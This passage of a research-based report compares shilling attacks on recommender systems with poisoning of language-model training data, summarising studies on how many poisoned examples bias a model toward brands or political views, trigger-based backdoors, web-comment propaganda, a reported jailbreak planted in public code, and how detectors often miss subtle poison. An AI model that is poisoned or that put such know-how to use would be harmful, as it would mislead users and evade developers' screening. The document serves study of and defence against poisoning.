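Neighbour methods have no such limit. Yan and Van Roy constructed a case in which each fake copies a genuine profile and adds wrong ratings for the items that profile left unrated. The fakes remain among the nearest neighbours no matter how many items the user rates, and the typical error stays at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly one point on a five-point scale.

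They also ran an experiment on Netflix ratings of 500 films. The training data contained 4,000 genuine users and either 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fakes, which gave the top rating to half of the films and plausible ratings to the others. A linear algorithm and an approximately linear one both stayed below the theoretical limit, while the neighbour method went far above it. The more robust algorithms were not less accurate in this test. For users with long histories, the neighbour method made the largest errors even without an attack.

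The fakes in that experiment promoted 250 films at once, whereas a seller usually promotes one product, and Yan and Van Roy state that their result does not protect any particular product. Under the formula, the total distortion across all the items a user rates can reach ln(1 ÷ (1 − r)), however many items there are, and all of it could fall on the target. With 10% fakes, that would allow a typical shift of about 0.9 points for one item. With 1%, it would allow 0.28 points, well below the shift that Lam and Riedl's smaller attack achieved against a neighbour method.

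### Votes among recommenders trained on different users

A certified recommender has a proven minimum performance under any attack up to a stated size. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts a technique used for classifiers, in which many models train on random parts of the data and vote. PORE draws a random sample of users, trains an ordinary recommender on their ratings alone, and counts the films it recommends to each of them as votes. It repeats this 100,000 times and recommends to each user the ten films with the most votes.

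A small sample of users will often contain no fakes, and fakes cannot affect a recommender trained without them. On MovieLens 100K, each sample contains 200 of the 943 users. If an attacker adds one fake user, 79% of samples will exclude it. With ten fakes, only about 9% of samples will contain none.

PORE guarantees that if there are at most *e* fake users, at least *r* of the ten films that would have been recommended to the user without an attack will still be recommended. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system and each fake user rates any number of films in any way. Because PORE estimates the votes from a limited number of samples, there is a chance of error, which Jia and colleagues set at no more than 0.1% for all users together. The operator needs clean ratings to calculate the guarantee.

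The size of the guarantee depends on how the votes fall. The most favourable case is one in which all of a user's votes go to the protected films and are evenly divided among them. At the default settings, the theorem then gives these upper limits for MovieLens 100K:

| Fake users added to 943 genuine ones | Most films out of ten that the guarantee can cover |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 |
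| 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 |

These figures are calculated from the theorem, and real guarantees would be smaller because votes spread over other films. On MovieLens 1M, with 6,040 users and samples of 500, the calculated guarantee reaches zero after 27 fake profiles, or about 0.45% of the user base. The guarantee therefore ends at or below the 1% attack that researchers commonly test. A guarantee of zero means that the theorem cannot rule out a successful attack of that size, though the attack may still fail.

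PORE's guarantee, though limited, improves on the one that Jia and colleagues derived from the older classifier method, which fell to zero with a single fake user on MovieLens 10M. PORE does better because it takes into account that an attacker who wants to replace several films must divide the affected votes among several substitutes.

But a promoter needs only one place on the list and can give all those votes to the target. If the guarantee covers eight films, the target could still take one of the other two places. The guarantee would have to cover all ten films to keep the target out, and at the default settings for MovieLens 100K it cannot do that against even one fake profile. Jia and colleagues designed PORE to defend against attacks that try to spoil recommendations in general, and left the promotion of a chosen item to future work.

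Voting had little effect on accuracy when there was no attack. With an item-based algorithm on MovieLens 100K, 33.3% of PORE's recommendations matched films that the researchers had held back from the user's ratings, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender. On MovieLens 1M, the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%. A different base algorithm was more accurate with voting on both datasets. These tests used larger samples of 300 and 1,000 users, which weaken the guarantee. By the same favourable calculation, the guarantee would end after 6 fakes instead of 10 on the smaller dataset, and after 13 instead of 27 on the larger one. Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy with other sample sizes, but very small samples would make the recommendations worse.

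### What newcomers and people with unusual tastes lose

All these methods reduce the influence of opinions that few others share, and some of those opinions are honest. If a trimmed recommender keeps three of the five genuine ratings in the book example, it keeps the three 2s and drops the 1 and the 3.

The reported accuracy figures are averages over all users, so they don't show how serious this is. Suppose ten of the 943 MovieLens users love silent films. A PORE sample that includes one of them will contain about two of the other nine on average, and about 12% of such samples will contain none of the other nine. A recommender trained on such a sample has little or no evidence about what a silent-film fan would enjoy. This is an inference from the sampling method, and testing it would require measuring accuracy separately for small groups.

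Small groups may also get less protection. Suppose 1% of profiles are fake and all of them imitate fans of a genre that attracts 1% of genuine users. Fakes would then make up about half the profiles with that taste. If the real fans would give the target a 2 and the fakes give it a 5, a linear algorithm would predict about 3.5 for a fan. A segment attack aims for this kind of shift within one group. The shift is consistent with Yan and Van Roy's limit because the average over all users would barely move.

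In principle, though, a system can avoid this loss to minorities. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a protocol for a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious user, and the guarantee holds simultaneously for every group of honest users, including groups with incompatible preferences. The setting differs from film ratings, but the result shows that a system can be robust without treating the majority's taste as correct. The influence limiter has a similar advantage because it keeps credit separately for each recipient, so a silent-film enthusiast who has no influence on most people can still earn influence with other enthusiasts.

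Newcomers are worse off, since Resnick and Sami proved that robustness must involve some loss for them. An operator can reduce that loss by making fake accounts harder to create, because it depends on how many the system must withstand. Yan and Van Roy considered asking every user for a credit card number. They thought this might work on some sites, but that on free services it would invade people's privacy and drive them away.

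## How much poisoned data does it take to bias a language model?

Lam and Riedl's attack on a recommender worked with fake profiles equal to 0.3% of users, and biasing a language model can take an even smaller share of poisoned data. In a 2023 experiment, 26 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning corpus of 52,000, or 0.05%, made about a quarter of a model's answers about Joe Biden negative. But when researchers tried to teach a model false claims in 2025, only 16% of its answers repeated them, even though half the data was poisoned. The amount an attacker needs depends largely on what the model's earlier training data contained about the target and on how researchers measure the bias.

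### The first experiments

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, tested whether poisoned data could make a model advertise McDonald's. They took 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-4 and replaced between 1% and 10% of the answers with ones that still answered the instruction but mentioned McDonald's. They chose which answers to replace at random, so most of the instructions involved had nothing to do with food. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OPT, an open model from Meta, on this data and counted how often the models mentioned the brand in response to about 15,000 new instructions.

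The models mentioned McDonald's more often as the share of poisoned data rose, and the larger models were more susceptible. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one poisoned model put McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo. Poisoned models scored about as well as a clean one on tests of general knowledge and truthfulness, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning. Counting mentions is a rough measure of promotion, though. One model gave "McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain" as an example of an unpopular opinion, and this counted as a success.

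*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) measured opinions instead of mentions. Yan and colleagues called the attack virtual prompt injection because the poisoned model behaves as if every question about Biden came with a hidden instruction, such as to describe him negatively. The poisoned examples paired questions about Biden with slanted answers and never included the instruction itself. Yan and colleagues mixed these examples into the Alpaca dataset, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the result, and asked it 200 new questions about Biden. ChatGPT then rated each answer as positive, neutral or negative.

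| Poisoned examples | Share of the corpus | Negative answers about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 26 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 52 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 260 | 0.5% | 44.5% |
| 520 | 1% | 44.5% |

Doubling the number of poisoned examples again, to 1,040, had no further effect. Yan and colleagues think this is because some prompts, such as a request to introduce Biden's key achievements, leave little room for criticism.

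The bias hardly spread to the model's answers about other people. With 520 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36% for Donald Trump. The segment attack on recommenders was similarly narrow. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes systematic political bias as the least concerning way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations should detect it fairly easily. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that this is true only if the evaluations include questions about the targeted person.

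Poisoned examples worked best when they were about the target. When Yan and colleagues instead used Shu and colleagues' approach, with 520 slanted answers to randomly chosen instructions, only 10.5% of the model's answers about Biden were negative. The attack also worked on models other than small open ones. After Yan and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean version. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

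### Why praise is harder to measure than criticism

Yan and colleagues also ran the attack in the other direction and tried two more targets. Each row of the table is for 520 poisoned examples.

| Target and direction | Clean model | Poisoned model | Change in points | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, negative | 0% | 44.5% | 44.5 | 100 |
| Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93% | 10.5 | 17.5 |
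| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 72% | 66 | 94 |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 97% | 15 | 18 |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 32% | 22 | 90 |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73% | 37.5 | 64.5 |

The clean model was already positive about Biden in 82.5% of its answers, so an attack praising him could add at most 17.5 points. The attack achieved 60% of that possible rise, a larger fraction than criticism achieved, although its effect in points was much smaller. On abortion, where the clean model was less positive, praise had the larger effect in points too. Predicted ratings in a recommender also have a ceiling.

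A high starting point also makes weak promotion hard to distinguish from chance. As a control, Yan and colleagues added 520 Biden examples with unslanted answers, and the share of positive answers fell from 82.5% to 78%. A promotional attack that raised the share by 4 or 5 points could therefore pass for normal variation. The share of negative answers changed by only half a point in the control, so even a mild smear would be noticeable.

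For a brand, a better measure may be how often the model chooses it over its rivals, as Draganov and colleagues did with their questions about favourites. Most brands are far from being the model's usual choice, so this measure has more room to rise if a brand is promoted.

### Brands and politicians in preference data

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, poisoned comparisons instead of instructions. In 3% of a public set of 160,800 pairs of answers, or about 4,800 pairs, they altered the preferred answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They also added the trigger question "What do you think?" to the end of the user's message in those pairs. They then trained 22 models with direct preference optimisation and measured how much more often each model mentioned the target when the trigger was present.

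The results varied widely between models. Averaged over the four targets, mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. Results also depended on the target. In Llama-2-7B, mentions of Trump rose by 96 points and mentions of Tesla by only 4. The trigger mattered too. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, using an out-of-place word as the trigger instead of the question increased the effect from 6 points to 97, with the same number of poisoned pairs.

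Without the trigger, most of the models mentioned the target about as often as clean models did. The experiment therefore shows that preference data can link a brand to a particular phrase, which is less useful to most advertisers than a general preference for the brand. However, customers might type "What do you think?" in ordinary use.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poison from 0.01% to 5% and fitted an equation to the results. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, where *r* is the poisoned share written as a fraction, it is:

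*log(frequency of mentions) = 143.37 × r − 7.41*

| Poisoned share | Frequency of mentions according to the equation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

The equation implies that poisoning 0.1% of the data has almost no effect and that most of the rise comes after 3%. Fu and colleagues nevertheless take this relationship as a sign that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. The equation can only be a rough guide, because when fitted to the same model's mentions of Trump, it predicts that nearly 190% of answers would mention him at a poisoning rate of 3%, which is impossible.

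### What a reviewer would see

Fu and colleagues print several of their altered answers. In one, a user asks about comfortable styles of trousers for boys. The original answer was a question about whether the user wanted something comfortable or sharp, and the altered one suggests comfortable pants of the kind Trump might wear on a casual day. In another, the reply to a question about travelling from New York to California mentions driving a Tesla. A reviewer could easily dismiss either as slightly odd. A third would be harder to miss, because the user talks about killing someone and the reply mentions the pleasure of a coffee at Starbucks.

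The altered answers were also longer, averaging about 67 words compared with 50 for the originals. But many unaltered answers are that long, so length alone would not identify the altered ones.

Slanted opinions are less conspicuous than brand names. When asked about Biden's position on gun violence, a model poisoned by Yan and colleagues correctly listed his proposals, then added that many critics thought he had not done enough. They found this kind of bias hard for people to identify without consulting other sources. GPT-4, however, rated the poisoned model's answers about Biden lower for quality, with an average of 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the clean model's.

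Shu and colleagues checked their poisoned examples with perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among four equally likely tokens. Awkward or unusual writing has a higher perplexity.

| Answers | Perplexity | Similarity in meaning to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.90 | 0.62 |
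| Poisoned, written by a language model | 4.86 | 0.51 |
| Poisoned, with "at McDonald's" inserted at random | 7.38 | 0.58 |

The random insertions read badly and stand out on perplexity, and they had less effect on the trained models. The fluent poison is much closer to clean text in perplexity but further from it in meaning than the insertions are, presumably because the writer had to steer each answer towards a burger chain. These are averages over 5,200 examples and do not show how much the clean and poisoned scores overlap, so we can't use them to estimate how many poisoned examples a filter would catch.

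### Upvotes from ordinary users

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could write or edit the training examples. Many chatbots also collect upvotes and downvotes from users, and developers may train on these votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, asked whether a user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers could plant a false claim in a model. Such a user can choose prompts that sometimes produce the claim, and upvote it whenever it appears.

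Hillel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them from the attacker. They then gave it multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option. The rate at which the model chose false statements about an invented animal rose from 5% to 65%. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.

The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples, the model still gave its original answers about the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. It seems much easier to teach a model to choose a false statement from two options than to produce it unaided, and a promoter usually needs the model to name the brand unaided.

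But when the same attack targeted programming, only 200 poisoned examples led the model to include an insecure setting that the attacker had upvoted in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it already knows how to do than to replace what it knows with a new claim. Recommending one familiar brand over another seems closer to the coding case, since the model already knows both, but they did not test brands.

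The training method may matter too. Most of these results come from a method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. Hillel and colleagues call the effect under direct preference optimisation comparable, but their figures for it are much lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

### Propaganda in web comments

An attacker who cannot reach the fine-tuning data could try to poison the web pages that developers collect for pretraining. Anyone can post on many sites, but most web text never reaches a model, because developers discard pages that look like spam or are badly written. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, from July 2026, estimates how often a planted comment would pass this filtering. The researchers replaced genuine comments with their own in saved copies of web pages.

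| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three stages | 0.13% |

By this estimate, an attacker would have to try about 750 randomly chosen pages for each one that reached the training data. According to the study, 0.13% of documents would still be more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of one such corpus. That comparison assumes that the attacker posts on every page that accepts comments.

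Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In the study's tests, rewriting removed cruder kinds of poison, such as text meant to make a model output nonsense, but about two-thirds of the propaganda claims remained. A claim that one car is more reliable than another is ordinary content, so a faithful rewrite will keep it.

To test the effect of the surviving comments, the researchers pretrained five small models on web text containing passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. When these passages made up 0.1% of the text, the models' preference for the promoted company rose by about 19 to 21 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of the effect, leaving the preference 7.4 points above normal in the smallest model and 2.6 points above normal in the largest (1.3 billion parameters).

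In that largest model, the remaining effect was 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at poisoning rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. A hundred times as much poison made no consistent difference, so these small effects could be due to chance. The evidence so far suggests that poisoning fine-tuning data is a more dependable way to promote something than poisoning pretraining data, although commercial models are far larger than any in this test.

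In at least one reported case, an outsider poisoned a commercial model through public web content, though not to promote anything. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model, and the text let users get around the model's safety restrictions.

### Is it the number or the share that matters?

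The number of poisoned documents may be a better measure than the poisoning rate, which all the studies above report. In 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues found that planting a backdoor, a behaviour that a trigger switches on, takes nearly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. According to Banerjee and Aarne's summary, 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models usually train on more text, so 250 documents are a smaller share of their training data.

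If promotional poisoning works the same way, a larger corpus makes screening harder. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would catch 225 of 250 poisoned examples in a corpus of any size, but it would also wrongly flag about 2,600 clean examples in a corpus of 52,000 and about 250,000 in a corpus of 5 million.

The web-propaganda experiment can be used to check this for preferences between companies. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were trained on more text. The number of poisoned tokens can be calculated from the poisoning rate.

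| Model size (parameters) | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The number of poisoned tokens predicted the bias better than their share of the training text did. Similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects, even though they made up a ten times smaller share of the larger model's training text. When the share stayed at 0.001%, the effect grew from 3 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens.

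Hillel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about user feedback. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 genuine ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the genuine feedback is mostly about other subjects and does not counteract them.

Clean examples about the target can counteract the poisoned ones, however. Yan and colleagues kept the number of poisoned Biden examples at 260 and added increasing numbers of unslanted ones. The middle column of the table includes the seven instructions mentioning Biden that were already in Alpaca.

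| Clean Biden examples added | Poison as a share of all Biden examples | Negative answers about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 65% | 29% |
| 260 | 49% | 21.5% |
| 390 | 40% | 14.5% |
| 520 | 33% | 13% |

Every row had the same number of poisoned examples, so the effect here depended on their share of the examples about Biden, not their share of the whole corpus. This may also explain the backdoor results. A rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so nearly all the training examples that contain it are poisoned, however large the corpus is.

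Two other results fit this explanation. Yan and colleagues found it easier to turn a model against OpenAI, then a fairly new company, than against abortion. They attributed the difference to the pretraining data, which reflects a much longer public discussion of abortion. Shu and colleagues got more mentions of an invented brand than of McDonald's. The web-propaganda result fits less well, because the larger models must also have been trained on more ordinary text about Boeing and Airbus, yet this did not weaken the poison. Perhaps clean text counteracts the poison only if it answers the same kind of question, such as which company is better.

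If this is right, new and obscure brands would be the easiest to promote, as films with few ratings were in MovieLens. They would also need the fewest poisoned examples, which would make the poison harder to find. PoisonBench cannot settle the question, because Fu and colleagues used one dataset of fixed size for the brand attacks, so the number and share of poisoned examples always rose together.

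### Who contributed the data?

Most recommender detectors need to know which contributions came from the same person. How much of this a language model's developer knows depends on how the data entered the training set. The last column of the table is an inference from how the defences work, since none of these studies tried a shilling detector.

| Source of the data | What the developer may know about the contributor | Recommender defences that could apply |
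|---|---|---|
| Published dataset, such as Alpaca | The publisher, but not who wrote each example | Those that look at the target or the text, without profiles |
| Examples from crowdworkers or suppliers | The worker or supplier, if somebody kept the records | Tests for unusual profiles and for groups with a common target |
| Comparisons by annotators | Who made each choice, if somebody kept the records | The same, plus disagreement with other annotators on the same pair |
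| Upvotes and downvotes from users | The account and the time of each vote | Nearly all, including burst detection and limits on each account's influence |
| Web pages | The website and the date of collection, but seldom who wrote a comment | Checks for sudden changes on a page |

User feedback is the type of fine-tuning data most like a recommender's data. An account that upvotes the same false claim 100 times would be easy to find, and an attacker who spread the votes over 100 accounts would create a group with an obvious common target. However, MovieLens users rate the same films, whereas chatbot users mostly rate answers from their own conversations, so two accounts rarely vote on the same thing. The developer would first have to group the answers by subject, and a detector could then find a target only if the grouping separated it from other subjects.

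Crowdsourced data can be nearly as informative. Shu and colleagues warn that volunteers can join some annotation projects anonymously, but these volunteers still have accounts. As with GroupLens's pseudonyms, a detector can work without real names if each example keeps its contributor's account identifier when the project publishes its data.

A web commenter's identity is usually lost before training begins. The propaganda study proposes some substitutes for it, such as treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. The last resembles searching a film's ratings for bursts.

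## Which of these detectors work on fine-tuning text?

Most shilling detectors have a counterpart for text, but researchers have seldom tested these counterparts on promotional poison. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of poison that makes a model insert a chosen name, animal, place or year into its answers, but leaves the evaluation of defences to future work. Yan and colleagues got the best direct result when they ran a quality filter on their poisoned Alpaca data. The filter removed more than 97% of the poison in three of six cases, but it also discarded 82% of the clean examples and was no better than random deletion at removing praise of Joe Biden.

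### Unusual sentiment

Rating deviation compares a user's rating with the item's average. To do the same for text, a program has to score how favourable each answer is to its subject, then compare that score with the usual score for clean text about the same subject.

Yan and colleagues' figures give an idea of how well this could work. The researchers used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write their poisoned answers. They also had it answer 200 test questions about each target, once normally and once with a request to slant the answers. The table shows what a filter for one kind of sentiment would flag.

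| Sentiment the filter looks for | Normal answers flagged | Slanted answers flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Biden | 0.5% | 44% | 88 |
| Negative about OpenAI | 4.5% | 76.5% | 17 |
| Negative about abortion | 11.5% | 34% | 3.0 |
| Positive about abortion | 40.5% | 83.5% | 2.1 |
| Positive about Biden | 86.5% | 98% | 1.1 |
| Positive about OpenAI | 91.5% | 97.5% | 1.1 |

Praise of Biden would not stand out the way criticism would, because the normal answers were already favourable. Rating deviation misses a fake 5 for a film that averages 4.5 for the same reason. These ratios are inferred from published figures and assume that the defender already knows which subject to score.

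Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, tested sentiment detectors on advertising. They added 25 examples promoting an invented company, Gibble, to a corpus of about 10,000. The resulting model mentioned Gibble in 69% of its summaries of product reviews and in none of its answers to other tasks. A second model, trained on the first one's answers, mentioned it in 77% of summaries.

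Two of the three detectors did not usefully separate poisoned answers from clean ones. A toxicity classifier scored both at zero, and a measure of hurtful language scored them at 0.008 and 0.006 respectively. The third, Regard, rates whether language is positive or negative. It rated 19% of the poisoned answers positive, compared with 3.1% of clean answers to the same prompts.

Chaudhari and colleagues treat this as evidence of stealth, because 61% of the clean answers were negative and the poisoned ones were more balanced. The difference could also help a defender, since a filter for positive summaries would flag poisoned ones about six times as often as clean ones. But it would miss 81% of the poisoned summaries, and if 1% of all summaries were poisoned, only about 6% of those it flagged would be poisoned.

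### Unusual words

A simpler approach is to count words and compare the counts with those in a reference corpus that the developer trusts:

*ratio = share of suspect examples containing the word ÷ share of reference examples containing it*

Only seven instructions in the original Alpaca data mention Biden. If every poisoned example names him and the corpus stays the same size, the counts would be:

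| Poisoned examples | Examples naming Biden | Ratio to the clean corpus | Share of these examples that are poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 33 | 4.7 | 79% |
| 52 | 59 | 8.4 | 88% |
| 520 | 527 | 75 | 99% |

This is a calculation rather than a test, and it assumes ideal conditions. A developer seldom has a clean copy of the same corpus. If they use a different dataset as the reference, many words will have high ratios because the subject matter differs. A new brand will be missing from the reference, but so will many misspellings and ordinary product names. The method therefore produces a list of unusual words, and somebody still has to decide which are suspicious.

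Counting words somewhat limits an attacker who promotes a single name, because repeating the name makes the poison more effective but should also make it easier to find. In *PoisonForge*, with 10 poisoned examples among about 1,000, naming the target five times per example instead of once raised the average success rate from 26% to 58%.

But some of the benchmark's attacks promoted a whole category, such as years within a range. The ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, and the trained models used about 39 different years, most of which were not in those examples. No single word would stand out much in such data. A viewpoint poses the same problem, because people can express it in many different words.

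*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) applies the same idea after training. It searches for phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's, so it needs no reference corpus.

### Fluency and quality

Perplexity filters remove text that a language model predicts poorly. In the McDonald's experiment, the fluent poison was only slightly harder to predict than the clean answers. In the Gibble experiment, the poison was easier to predict, with an average perplexity of 7.8 compared with 14.1 for the clean answers. A perplexity filter would therefore tend to remove clean examples first.

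The likely reason is that the clean answers came from different sources. GPT-4 wrote them in the McDonald's experiment, while those in the Gibble experiment came from a collection of older language datasets. Language models wrote the poison in both. If this explanation is right, perplexity mainly separates machine-written text from other text, and much legitimate fine-tuning data is now machine-written.

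Yan and colleagues used ChatGPT to rate the quality of every example and kept only those above a threshold. They expected this filter to work because the poisoned answers followed a hidden instruction, and so did not quite match the visible one. Each test began with 52,002 examples, 520 of them poisoned. They reported the size and poisoning rate of each filtered corpus, which together give the number of poisoned examples that survived.

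| Poison | Examples kept | Poisoning rate after filtering | Poisoned examples left | Poison removed | Loss of quality from slanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI | 9,139 | 0.03% | 3 | 99% | 2.4 |
| For OpenAI | 9,148 | 0.13% | 12 | 98% | 1.1 |
| Against Biden | 9,170 | 0.15% | 14 | 97% | 2.1 |
| Against abortion | 9,199 | 0.70% | 64 | 88% | 0.8 |
| For abortion | 9,217 | 0.90% | 83 | 84% | 0.6 |
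| For Biden | 9,260 | 1.14% | 106 | 80% | 0.6 |

The filter removed 80% of the poison, but it also removed 82% of the clean data in every case. Deleting examples at random at that rate would have left about 93 poisoned ones. The filter left 106 pro-Biden examples, which is slightly worse than chance, and it did only slightly better than chance with pro-abortion examples.

The last column helps explain the pattern. It shows how much lower GPT-4 rated text-davinci-003's test answers, on a ten-point scale, when the model slanted them. The filter generally caught the poison that lowered quality most. Criticism of Biden lowered the rating by 2.1 points, and praise by only 0.6. This suggests that the filter detects promotion only when it makes an answer noticeably worse, which a competent advertiser would try to avoid.

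After filtering, the biases for and against OpenAI and the bias against Biden fell to about the level of a clean model. The other three biases weakened but did not disappear. The pro-Biden bias weakened even though the poisoning rate had risen from 1% to 1.14%. But the number of poisoned examples had fallen by four-fifths and the model trained for far fewer steps, and either change could explain the weaker effect.

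The filter discards 42,000 clean examples to remove 500 poisoned ones, so it is unsuitable for a team that needs most of its data. But Yan and colleagues cite evidence that a small, high-quality corpus can be enough for instruction tuning, and a team that already planned to discard most of its examples would get this protection without losing any more data.

### Asking a model to find the bias

A model can also look for bias directly, rather than rate quality. Chaudhari and colleagues asked Qwen2-32B, a general-purpose language model, to rate examples from 1 (minimal bias) to 10 (extreme bias). The advertisements scored low, and the distribution of their scores looked the same as that of clean examples from other tasks.

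Before this test, the attackers had revised the poison until it scored low with a smaller model from the same family as the judge. The result therefore applies to attackers who expect such a judge, and a careless advertiser might be caught more often.

A general judge also has to look for every possible bias at once. Chaudhari and colleagues recommend, but did not test, separate rules for each task, such as a rule against suggesting other products in summaries of product reviews. This rule would catch one of their examples, in which a summary of a complaint about broken glass ends by recommending Gibble Shopping.

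The SemanticShield results offer some indirect support, since a small model fine-tuned to recognise fake recommender accounts beat a much larger general one. But no simple rule could forbid naming a product when the user asks which one to buy, and promoters most want to influence those answers.

### From weak loadings to strong ones

The textual counterpart of Mehta's principal component method examines a language model's representations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes an example. Examples that the model treats similarly have similar representations.

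Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed the method for images. In one test, they added a small mark to pictures of planes and labelled them as birds. These pictures moved the average representation of the "bird" class and increased the variation within it. The method looks for the direction in which that extra variation lies. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes the steps: collect the representations of all the examples in a class, subtract their average, and find the direction *v* along which they differ most. Each example's score is its distance from the average along that direction:

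*score = |(representation − average representation) · v|*

The examples with the highest scores are the suspects. An invented case shows when this works. Suppose that clean examples have a variance of 1 in most directions, and a variance of 3 in one direction that separates cookery from programming. The poisoned examples are 10 units from the rest, in a direction of their own. If ε is the poisoning rate, the variance in that direction is:

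*variance = 1 + ε × (1 − ε) × 10²*

| Poisoning rate | Variance in the poison's direction | Variance between subjects | What the method finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.75 | 3 | The poison |
| 1% | 1.99 | 3 | The difference between cookery and programming |
| 0.05% | 1.05 | 3 | The same |

When 5% of the examples are poisoned, the poisoned ones score about 9.5 and nearly all the clean ones score below 3. At 1%, the method picks the wrong direction and flags people's recipes. This mistake is probably more likely with fine-tuning text, which covers many subjects and has no classes such as "bird" to narrow the comparison.

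Mehta's detector uses the same mathematics as spectral signatures but the opposite rule. It flags users with weak loadings on the leading components, because genuine users share tastes that the random filler in fake profiles does not follow. Spectral signatures flag examples with strong scores, because poisoned examples share a feature that clean ones lack. Applying Mehta's rule to text would flag the examples closest to the average, which are probably the most ordinary ones in the corpus.

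Later versions are designed to avoid picking the wrong direction. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that one direction was not always enough for programs, so it combined the scores from ten. It then removed 1.5 times as many examples as it assumed were poisoned. Like Mehta's method, this requires guessing how many examples are poisoned. A developer who assumed that 1% of 52,000 examples were poisoned would remove 780. If only 26 were poisoned, at least 754 of the removed examples would be clean.

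SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses robust statistics to estimate how clean examples vary. It then rescales the representations so that ordinary variation is about equal in every direction. In the invented case, the variance between subjects would shrink from 3 to 1, and poison at a rate of 1% would stand out. Poison at 0.05% would still be invisible, because in a corpus of 52,000 examples with 768 numbers each, chance alone would give some direction a variance of about 1.26, well above the poison's 1.05.

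Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed in 2018, reduces each example's representation to a few numbers and sorts the examples into two clusters. It treats one cluster, usually the smaller, as poison. Like the similar recommender method, it can therefore flag examples even when all are clean.

### Results on code, images and text

The most detailed test of these methods on something like promotion used computer code. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned models that autocomplete code so that they favoured an insecure encryption mode or an insecure version of the SSL protocol over safer alternatives, either for everybody or only for chosen projects. The researchers set up the detectors with some of the attacker's own examples, which a real defender would not have.

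| Model | What the poison promoted | Affected users | Clustering: false positives | Clustering: recall | Spectral: false positives | Spectral: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Encryption mode | Everybody | 81% | 86% | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-2 | SSL version | Everybody | 45% | 75% | 49% | 43% |
| GPT-2 | Encryption mode | Chosen projects | 41% | 92% | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-2 | SSL version | Chosen projects | 43% | 73% | 57% | 57% |
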